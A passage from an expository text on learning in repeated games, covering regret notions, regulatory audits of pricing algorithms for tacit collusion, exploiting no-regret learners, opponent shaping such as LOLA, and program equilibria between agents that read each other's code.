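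Low swap regret takes more work. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get it from any algorithm with low external regret. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and the copy for action A handles the rounds in which the agent plays A. Each copy recommends a probability for every action. The agent chooses its own probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities and following its recommendation produces each action with the same probability as before. Suppose there are two actions, and copy A recommends A with probability 0.8 while copy B recommends A with probability 0.4. The agent then plays A with probability 2/3, because following copy A two thirds of the time and copy B one third of the time also produces A with probability 2/3. Each copy learns from the payoffs, weighted by the probability that the agent played its action. If the external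 regret of every copy vanishes, so does the agent's swap regret.

### When every agent has low regret

If all the agents in a game keep their external regret low, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If they keep their swap regret low, the frequencies approach the correlated equilibria. The proof is short:

1. Write down the joint action from each of the n rounds. A mediator picks one of these rounds at random and tells each agent the action it took in that round.
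2. An agent that obeys expects its average payoff over the n rounds.
3. An agent that commits to action a in advance expects what a would have earned on average against the others' moves. The most it can gain this way is its external regret.
4. An agent that hears its action and then applies a rule φ can gain at most its swap regret.
5. As the regrets shrink to zero, so do these gains, which is what the two definitions of equilibrium require.

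Each agent needs only its own payoffs and the others' moves, so these rules are uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it concerns Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomise independently, whereas the moves of learners who respond to the same history are often correlated. In the proof, that shared history replaces the mediator's signal.

As with fictitious play, the players' current policies may keep changing even when their average policies converge. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights against itself in rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium. After 2,000 rounds, one player's probability of throwing Rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138. The average policies still approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and many poker programs compute their average policies by running regret matching at every decision point.

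### The regret of always playing Up

In the Up-Down game, Down always gives the row player a payoff one higher than Up does, so the row player's external regret per round equals the share of rounds in which it plays Up. A no-regret row player therefore has to play Down almost all the time.

Suppose the column player responds to the row player's previous action, playing Right after Up and Left after Down. In the long run, as before, always playing Up earns 3 a round and always playing Down earns 2. But always playing Up has an external regret of 1 per round, because Down would have earned 4 against the column player's Rights. Always playing Down has no external regret, so this standard favors it even though it earns less.

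Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the formula's use of an impossible comparison, in which the agent plays Down while the opponent goes on reacting to Up. They also point out that an agent can do terribly and still have low regret if it finds an action that makes the opponent respond in a way that leaves every action with an equally bad payoff.

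Their remedy is *policy regret*. Let uᵗ(a¹, …, aᵗ) be the agent's payoff in round t as a function of everything it has done so far, including the effect on the opponent. Policy regret per round is

max over a of (1/n) Σ [uᵗ(a, …, a) − uᵗ(a¹, …, aᵗ)].

The agent now compares its earnings with what it would have earned if it had played action a from the beginning and the opponent had reacted. Over n rounds of the Up-Down game, always playing Up earns 3n. If the column player starts with Right, always playing Down earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 2n + 2. The policy regret of always playing Down is therefore (n − 2)/n per round, which approaches 1 as n grows.

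The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the same reversal. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 a round. Defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so the cooperator has an external regret of 2. The table gives long-run values per round.

| Opponent | Agent's policy | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column player who answers the last action | Always Up | 3 | 1 | 0 |
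| | Always Down | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| | Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two no-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting in nearly every round, because each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to an agent's total regret. They each earn about 1 per round.

External regret and policy regret are the same when the other agents don't react to what the agent does. A small trader in a huge market, for example, can reasonably take prices as given.

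### Which opponents allow low policy regret

No learning rule can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who never forgets the agent's first action. Suppose the agent is equally likely to open with A or B. The opponent makes the reward in every later round 0 if the agent opened with A and 1 if it opened with B, whatever else the agent does. On average, the agent's policy regret is about 1/2 per round, though its external regret is zero. Grim trigger is almost as unforgiving, since a single test defection ends cooperation for good.

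An agent can keep its policy regret small if its opponent remembers only the agent's last m actions. The agent divides the rounds into blocks, plays one action throughout each block, and gives an ordinary no-regret algorithm the block's average payoff as if it came from a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block depend on what the agent did in earlier blocks. In the Up-Down game, with blocks of 47 rounds and a column player who responds to the agent's last action, the average payoff is 2.96 for a block of Up that follows a block of Down and 2.04 for a block of Down that follows a block of Up, so the algorithm can now identify Up as the better action.

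With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions and an opponent who remembers one action, this method's policy regret is at most about 0.043 per round over a million rounds. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for external regret. Later researchers showed that no method can improve on this rate when the agent sees only its own payoffs. The agent also has to know enough about its opponent to believe that the opponent's memory is limited, so using policy regret again requires some assumptions about other agents.

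Low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, as they are in the table. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves barely changes what the algorithm does next. Multiplicative weights is stable. But their theorem measures policy regret by changing only the agent's last m actions, where m is small compared with √n. If both players in the Up-Down game use multiplicative weights, they end up at Down-Left, and by this measure the row player has almost no policy regret because a few rounds of Up would have made little difference. A longer run of Up would have made a difference, because Left earns the column player only 1 more than Right against Down, while Right earns 2 more than Left against Up. After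 1,000 rounds of Down, it takes about 500 rounds of Up to make Right look better.

### Auditing pricing algorithms

If "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting, the demand to defect benefits customers. Competing sellers would like to keep prices high, and some learning algorithms do so in simulations without communicating. American law generally treats collusion as illegal only if the sellers expressly agreed to it. One reason is that a remedy is hard to find. In 1988, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

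External and swap regret leave out how other agents would react if the agent chose differently. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators require pricing algorithms to have low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. A seller can meet this requirement regardless of what its competitors do. Each seller logs its prices, its sales and the probabilities with which it chose each price. The auditor uses those probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned, as an agent that sees only its own payoffs would. The auditor then calculates the seller's regret for every production cost in a plausible range, and passes the seller if the regret is low for at least one of them.

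An example in the paper shows why external regret is too weak a test. Sellers 1 and 2 have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose both sellers charge 0.66, except that seller 1 charges 0.3 to buyers it recognises as valuing both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would have earned about 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

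Hartline and colleagues also see algorithms with low policy regret as a problem, because such algorithms can learn that undercutting will provoke a price war. The best policy for a seller that accounts for its competitors' reactions may be one the audit is designed to catch.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes a requirement that sellers choose every possible price with positive probability. Where the log doesn't show what a price would have earned, its version of the audit uses the highest regret consistent with the data. The paper also describes a market in which both sellers have vanishing external regret and neither has private information, yet prices stay above the competitive level in a constant fraction of rounds.

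The audit's main weakness is that the regulator may not know the sellers' costs. In the example, a seller with a cost of 0.1 who always charges 0.66 against a competitor at 0.66 behaves exactly like an honest seller with a cost of about 0.38. If the regulator considers 0.38 plausible, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers, and recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market. The audit also needs a lot of data, and it fails sellers who are merely bad at setting prices.

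Prices can also rise without threats or agreement when only one seller has low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which production is free, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. One seller adopts any no-regret algorithm. The other then looks for a profitable policy among those that ignore what its competitor does. Suppose it draws its price at random, so that the chance of a price above p is 0.37/p for any p from 0.37 to just below 1, and the chance of a price of exactly 1 is 0.37. The no-regret seller then earns about 0.37 from any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to 0.

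Hartline's audit would pass the learner and fail the other seller, who could have earned nearly 1 a round by always charging slightly less than the learner. So testing one seller is not enough to protect buyers. If both sellers have vanishing swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. Threats are useless in that game because there is no later round in which to carry them out, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains.

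A seller who fails may not have colluded. Hartline notes that a seller who keeps its price high to lead others upwards looks the same as one who has no idea what to charge, and describes both as non-competitive. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers with a wrong model of demand can also arrive at high prices. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* argues that technical and economic tests could let courts deal with tacit collusion by algorithms, since courts can examine how an algorithm sets prices and forbid it without setting prices themselves. According to SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, a California law in force since January 2026 covers only explicit collusion through shared pricing tools.

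## Acting on agents that learn in response

A seller can benefit from its competitors' learning by keeping its price high so that they learn to do the same. Best response and external regret both leave this possibility out because they hold the other agents' behaviour fixed. Shoham and colleagues concluded from the Up-Down game that with several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". While an agent adjusts to the others, they also adjust to it, so its policy partly determines theirs.

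### Leading by commitment

In the Up-Down game, a row player who commits to Up gets 3 a round in the long run, instead of the 2 it gets from Down. It can do better by mixing the two. If it plays Up with probability p, the column player expects 1 − p from Left and 2p from Right, so Right is better whenever p is above 1/3. When the column player plays Right, the row player expects 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p, which rises as p falls. The row player should therefore play Up just over a third of the time.

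| Row player's commitment | Column player's best response | Row player gets | Column player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Down | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Always Up | Right | 3 | 2 |
| Up 40 per cent of the time | Right | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Up just over a third of the time | Right | almost 11/3 | about 2/3 |

Economists call the player who commits the leader and the other the follower, and name the leader's target after Heinrich von Stackelberg. The *Stackelberg value* is

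max of u₁(α, b) over all α and b such that b is a best response to α,

where α is the leader's policy, b is the follower's action and u₁ is the leader's expected payoff. In the Up-Down game it is 11/3. The row player can get as close to this as it likes, but to reach it exactly it needs the column player to choose Right when both actions are equally good. With ties broken this way, a leader never gets less than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its own part of that equilibrium. In zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value is simply the value of the game.

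The column player also prefers Up-Right to Down-Left, but the row player's best mixture gives it a payoff of only about 2/3. A column player that understood this plan might refuse to play Right until the row player played Up more often.

The best commitment also depends on how the follower learns. The column player in the last section responds only to the row player's last action. Against that player, a row player who plays Up with probability p averages 2 + p, so playing Up 40 per cent of the time earns 2.4. The row player can earn close to 11/3 only if the follower responds to how often each action is played over the long run.

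### What a no-regret learner gives away

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player (the "optimiser") can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing external regret. This holds as long as, for each of the learner's actions, no mixture of its other actions does at least as well whatever the optimiser plays.

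The proof relies on a strategy that makes each of the learner's mistakes add to its regret. If the row player plays Up 40 per cent of the time, each round of Left adds an expected 0.2 to the column player's regret for not playing Right. With multiplicative weights, that regret averages at most about 0.033 per round over 10,000 rounds, so the column player chooses Left in at most 17 per cent of them. Each round of Left lowers the row player's payoff by 2, so its average payoff is at least 3.27. Over a million rounds, the guaranteed average rises to 3.57.

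The row player can't average more than 11/3 per round against a no-regret column player in the long run. If it plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then switches to Down, a column player who responds to overall frequencies will keep playing Right for about 2,000 more rounds. The row player gets 4 in each of those rounds, but its average over all 3,000 is still 11/3. Deng and colleagues proved that this limit holds whenever the learner has only two actions.

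With three actions, the learner can lose much more. The table adapts their example, with the optimiser choosing the row.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and if it plays Bottom less often, it doesn't profit from Right. Now suppose the learner starts with Left and always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what multiplicative weights does. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

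1. During the first 500 rounds the learner plays Left. The totals reach 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Mid.
2. In the next 50 rounds, Left's total falls back to 0.
3. Mid's total needs all of the last 500 rounds to climb back to 0, so for 450 rounds the learner plays Right and the optimiser gets 2 each time.

The optimiser averages 0.9 a round. The learner earns 0 in total, and playing any single action throughout would not have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have earned 1 more in each of those 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

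If the learner has low swap regret, the optimiser can't average much more than its Stackelberg value. In the rounds where the learner played Right, Right must be close to a best response to the frequencies of the optimiser's moves. Otherwise the learner would have done much better by playing another action in those rounds, and its swap regret would be high. The optimiser therefore did about as well in those rounds as it would have by committing to those frequencies, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for every other action.

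Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning rule without it, there is a game in which an optimiser earns a constant amount per round above the Stackelberg value. Hartline notes that the protection can take a long time to take effect, and that it requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several moves. If players have limited budgets, a learner can't guarantee low swap regret, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026).

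An optimiser facing several learners may get less than the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners. The usual definition of that value assumes that the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response, but no-regret learners needn't reach one.

### How hard it is to exploit a learner fully

In zero-sum games, a no-regret learner can lose only a little, and we know fairly well how an opponent can win that amount. For example, suppose a learner in matching pennies wins when the coins match. After each round, it multiplies an action's weight by e^0.1 if that action would have won and by e^−0.1 if it would have lost. An opponent who alternates heads and tails breaks even on average in odd rounds, when the weights are equal. In even rounds, the learner plays the opponent's previous side with probability 0.55, so the opponent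 wins about 0.1 on average, or about 0.05 a round over the whole game.

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses both this kind of gain and a second one. Let η be the learner's step size, which was 0.1 in the example. Against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the optimiser does best by playing one fixed mixture of actions, which it can compute quickly. Its total gain above the value of the game is at most ln m/η, where m is the number of the learner's actions. When play happens in separate rounds, the optimiser can often gain in proportion to ηT over T rounds by switching back and forth, as in matching pennies.

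*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs a strategy that, over T rounds against a learner with learning rate η, extracts at least a constant fraction of the larger of 1/η and ηT. A learner with a small η is slow to abandon bad actions, and one with a large η overreacts. If η is about 1/√T, both losses grow only like √T, so the loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

Other games are much harder to plan for. Assos and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best total against a learner that uses fictitious play. They noted that the proof involves telling a best total of T from one of T − 1, so the optimiser might still come very close. They also noted that fictitious play isn't a no-regret rule, so the result doesn't cover no-regret learners.

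Later results removed both limits. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that against multiplicative weights, a fast algorithm can fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of learners that favour actions with high total past payoffs, and shows that randomising doesn't help the optimiser.

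These hardness results are worst-case and concern the gain beyond the Stackelberg value. A leader who knows both players' payoffs can compute a Stackelberg commitment quickly. A more common obstacle is that the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites a result that finding a good commitment by trial and error can take exponentially many rounds if the learner is slow to forget.

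### Shaping another agent's learning

In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader gains nothing by committing to a fixed mixture, because defection is the follower's best response to any mixture. The Stackelberg value of the one-round game is therefore only 1. To do better, the leader needs a policy that reacts to the follower's actions, such as tit-for-tat, and the follower has to learn a policy for the whole repeated game. *Opponent shaping* is when an agent chooses its own updates to steer this kind of learning.

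Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known early method, called LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ¹ in whatever direction raises V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step the other agent is about to take if it is a naive learner with step size η. This leads to the update

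change in θ¹ = δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²,

where δ is the LOLA agent's own step size. The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in θ² with how far θ¹ influences the direction in which agent 2 moves.

In the Up-Down game, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Right. The row player's expected payoff is 2 − p + 2q, and the column player's is 1 − p − q + 3pq. A naive row player always lowers p, because the gradient of its payoff with respect to p is −1. A LOLA row player changes p by δ(6η − 1), where δ is its own step size and η is the step size it assumes for the column player, so it raises p if η is above 1/6.

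The formula does not keep q between 0 and 1. Suppose the row player accounts for these limits and η is above 1/6. If the column player already plays Right all the time, playing Up more often cannot raise q further, and p drifts down to about 1/3, which is the Stackelberg mixture. But if the column player always plays Left and p is below 1/3, the next step leaves q at 0. The row player then sees no benefit in playing Up, and play stays at Down-Left. To escape, the row player would have to plan more than one step ahead.

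Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54.

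The Coin Game is a grid world where taking the other player's coins hurts that player. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

### When both agents try to lead

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false for both agents if both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. An agent could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but the opponent might be making the same assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this reasoning has no natural end. A more accurate model of the opponent does not always help, either. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent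 with one that correctly expected it to use LOLA, both did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents.

Two agents who both try to lead can do worse than two who don't. In chicken, a driver committed to going straight gets 7 against a follower, but two such drivers crash and each get 0. In the Up-Down game, suppose the row player plays Up 40 per cent of the time, waiting for the column player to learn Right, while the column player sticks to Left, waiting for the row player to give up. They average 1.6 and 0.6 a round, less than the 2 and 1 they would get from Down-Left.

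Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma can produce *extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With the payoffs used earlier, an extortioner might cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

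A player who always defects against an extortioner gets 1 per round. A player who always cooperates gets about 1.91, while the extortioner gets about 3.73. A naive learner that improves its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms. But if two extortioners play each other and neither changes its policy, they eventually both defect in the same round and then defect forever.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they looked only a few steps ahead, but got low rewards when they looked many steps ahead. The researchers froze a policy from a run with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the low rewards came from two agents trying to extort each other. With only a few steps,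 the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, so the agent also learns to deal with an opponent that resists extortion.

### Learning in mixed company

Meulemans and colleagues' method treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment. One long episode contains many repeated games, and the other agent updates its policy between them. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole series of games and uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total return across them, so it doesn't need to know the other agent's parameters or learning rule.

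Naive learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game can affect later rounds in every game. Meulemans and colleagues' method credits each action with the later returns from the entire batch. When they trained the same networks with an earlier method that gives future games too little weight, the whole group ended up defecting.

The outcome depended as much on which agents trained together as on how they trained. Learning-aware agents extorted naive learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected, because no agent could observe another learning and so discover that defection has bad consequences later. In mixed groups, the naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop always defecting, and the learning-aware agents pushed one another from extortion towards cooperation.

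*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result without dividing the agents into two kinds. It trained neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced.

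The networks learned to work out the opponent's policy during a game and adapt to it. This made them open to extortion, as Weis and colleagues showed by freezing one network and training another against it. When two networks that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Networks that trained with the full mixture of opponents learned to cooperate across 10 training runs. Those that trained only with each other, or that knew from the start who they were facing, ended in mutual defection. The networks were small and played only one game, so the results may not carry over to larger systems. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies a related design to language models, where the shaper's memory is a running summary of past actions in the prompt.

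*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a learning rule that a program discovered by trial and error. After each match, a network takes the agent's payoffs and the moves it observed as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. The network trained over lifetimes of 100 matches. At first, 40 per cent of its training was against copies of itself, 40 per cent against naive learners and 20 per cent against players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. It then faced six rounds of opponents trained to beat it.

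The discovered rule had the best average score in tournaments across five games, even though some of its rivals could read their opponents' policies. It also scored highest when playing itself, but this is weaker evidence that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. In training against copies, the rule's reward was the average of both agents' payoffs, so increasing its partner's payoff directly increased its own reward.

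### Whether selfish learning survives

Learning rules that seek only the agent's own payoff may die out if they compete with other rules over the long run. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A selfish learner tried small random changes to its policy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs with two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation.

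They compared this with a rule under which a player mostly tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when they are far apart. When at least one player used this rule, most pairs ended up cooperating, including pairs that began by always defecting. If the other player was selfish, the player using the rule began to cooperate occasionally, then conditionally, until cooperation was also the selfish player's best response.

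McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread through a population. When they measured success by payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. When they measured it after about 60 steps, the fair-minded rule won even from a small initial share. Between those points, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish players already reach the highest total payoff, such as a version of the battle of the sexes.

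The simulations show that this rule can displace selfish learning, but not that it could resist every other rule. It also requires the other player's payoffs, which many learners don't know.

People don't always learn selfishly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced an extortionate program and others a generous one. Against either program, they would have earned the most by always cooperating. Participants cooperated about 31 per cent of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, this had risen to 85 per cent against the generous program but only 33 per cent against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew beforehand that they were playing a computer.

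## When others can read, predict or resemble the agent

Tit-for-tat gives a patient opponent a reason to cooperate, but only because there are later rounds. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only best response if the agent's action doesn't affect the other player's.

But if the other player can read the agent's policy before acting, their action may depend on it. It is also unclear what to hold fixed when the other player is a copy of the agent and will probably make the same choice for the same reasons.

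### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a joint choice of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

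One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game lasts one round. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea goes back at least to a 1984 paper by McAfee. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too.

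We are still changing one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, but the fixed choice is now a program, whose action can change with the code it reads.

This makes a great many outcomes possible. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state Tennenholtz's theorem as follows. A program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the players could produce it by randomising independently, and each player gets at least the lowest payoff to which the others could hold them. (The theorem restricts the programs so that they always finish running.) In the Up-Down game, those lowest payoffs are 2 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player. Up-Right pays 3 and 2, so the following programs can sustain it:

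- The row player's program plays Up if the column player has submitted the expected program. Otherwise it plays Up with probability 1/3.
- The column player's program plays Right if the row player has submitted the expected program. Otherwise it plays Left.

A row player who submits something else gets at most 2, and a column player who does so gets at most 2/3.

Some program equilibria are lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program might always cooperate with its expected partner, while the partner cooperates only half the time. The first program then gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. If each program defects against any unexpected program, the player who gets 1.5 can't do better by switching programs, because the other would defect and hold them to at most 1. Readable programs make cooperation possible, but they also give the players many more equilibria to choose among.

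### Recognising a partner with different code

Comparing code is fragile. If two people write the same cooperative program but name a variable differently, their programs will defect against each other.

A better program could cooperate whenever it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It might seem that two such programs would each wait for the other, but they cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

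1. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate with each other.
2. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true.
3. The programs' proof system is strong enough to prove step 2.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. So P has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program has to eventually stop searching for proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length. It still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough. No other program can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will. They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, though some of their results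 depend on an open question about how long certain proofs are.

It may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, but a program can still run one to see what it does. Cooper and colleagues describe a program by Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 0.05. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. A program that always defects against this one gets an average payoff of only 1.2.

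With three players, each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

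A player often knows something about the other program without being able to read it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If the distribution is the same whatever the other player submits, the players are playing the ordinary game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative distributions allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread.

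### Writing a policy in response to another

Most learning agents today are neural networks, which are hard for other agents to read. A network may have millions of parameters, and very different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, from December 2025, instead represents each policy as ordinary source code and uses a language model to read it. Its method, programmatic iterated best response, works like this:

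1. Start with a program for each of two agents.
2. Show a language model one agent's program and ask it to write a good response for the other agent.
3. Run the new program. Report any errors, along with a record of play and the payoffs, and use this feedback to revise the instructions to the model. Repeat several times.
4. Swap the agents' roles and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the pair of programs that earned the highest total payoff.

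The experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini and games in which the agents' interests coincided. In one game, the best joint action gave each agent 11 points, but both lost 30 if one of them chose a particular wrong action. The programs quickly reached the best total, 22, and did equally well in two other simple games. They were less reliable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Some runs came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end.

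These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium. The language model reads the other agent's code while writing a response, but the finished program doesn't, so unlike Tennenholtz's programs, it can't punish a partner who later submits different code. Also, when agents share a payoff, their best joint action is already a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma would be a harder test, because a model that writes a best response to fixed actions will write a program that defects.

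### Playing against a copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and neither can read the other's code. If the copy is exact and in the same situation, both will make the same choice, so each will get either 3 or 1.

The resemblance may be imperfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4. The same calculation applies to an opponent who predicts the agent's choice with accuracy q and then makes the choice it predicted.

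Defecting can be the better choice even when two players usually match. If 95 per cent of people defect and everyone chooses independently, two people make the same choice 90.5 per cent of the time. But a cooperator meets another cooperator only 5 per cent of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.15 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should compare 3q with 5 − 4q at all. *Evidential decision theory* says that it should, because the agent's choice is evidence about the other player's. *Causal decision theory* says that the agent should consider only what its choice brings about. Since the choice doesn't affect what the other player does, the agent should use the same probability of cooperation, p, for both of its options. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p. In symbols, the two theories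 define the best response differently:

- evidential: choose a to maximise Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b)
- causal: choose a to maximise Σ P(b) × u(a, b)

Here a is the agent's action, b is the other player's, and u is the agent's payoff. The two formulas agree if the agent thinks the choices are independent, as Nash equilibrium assumes.

In the best argument for defecting, a friend can see what the copy has chosen and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise defecting in either case, because it gets the agent 5 instead of 3 if the copy has cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy has defected. The agent knows this in advance, so it can follow the advice without hearing it. On this view, cooperating because it would be good news about the copy makes the same mistake as avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill.

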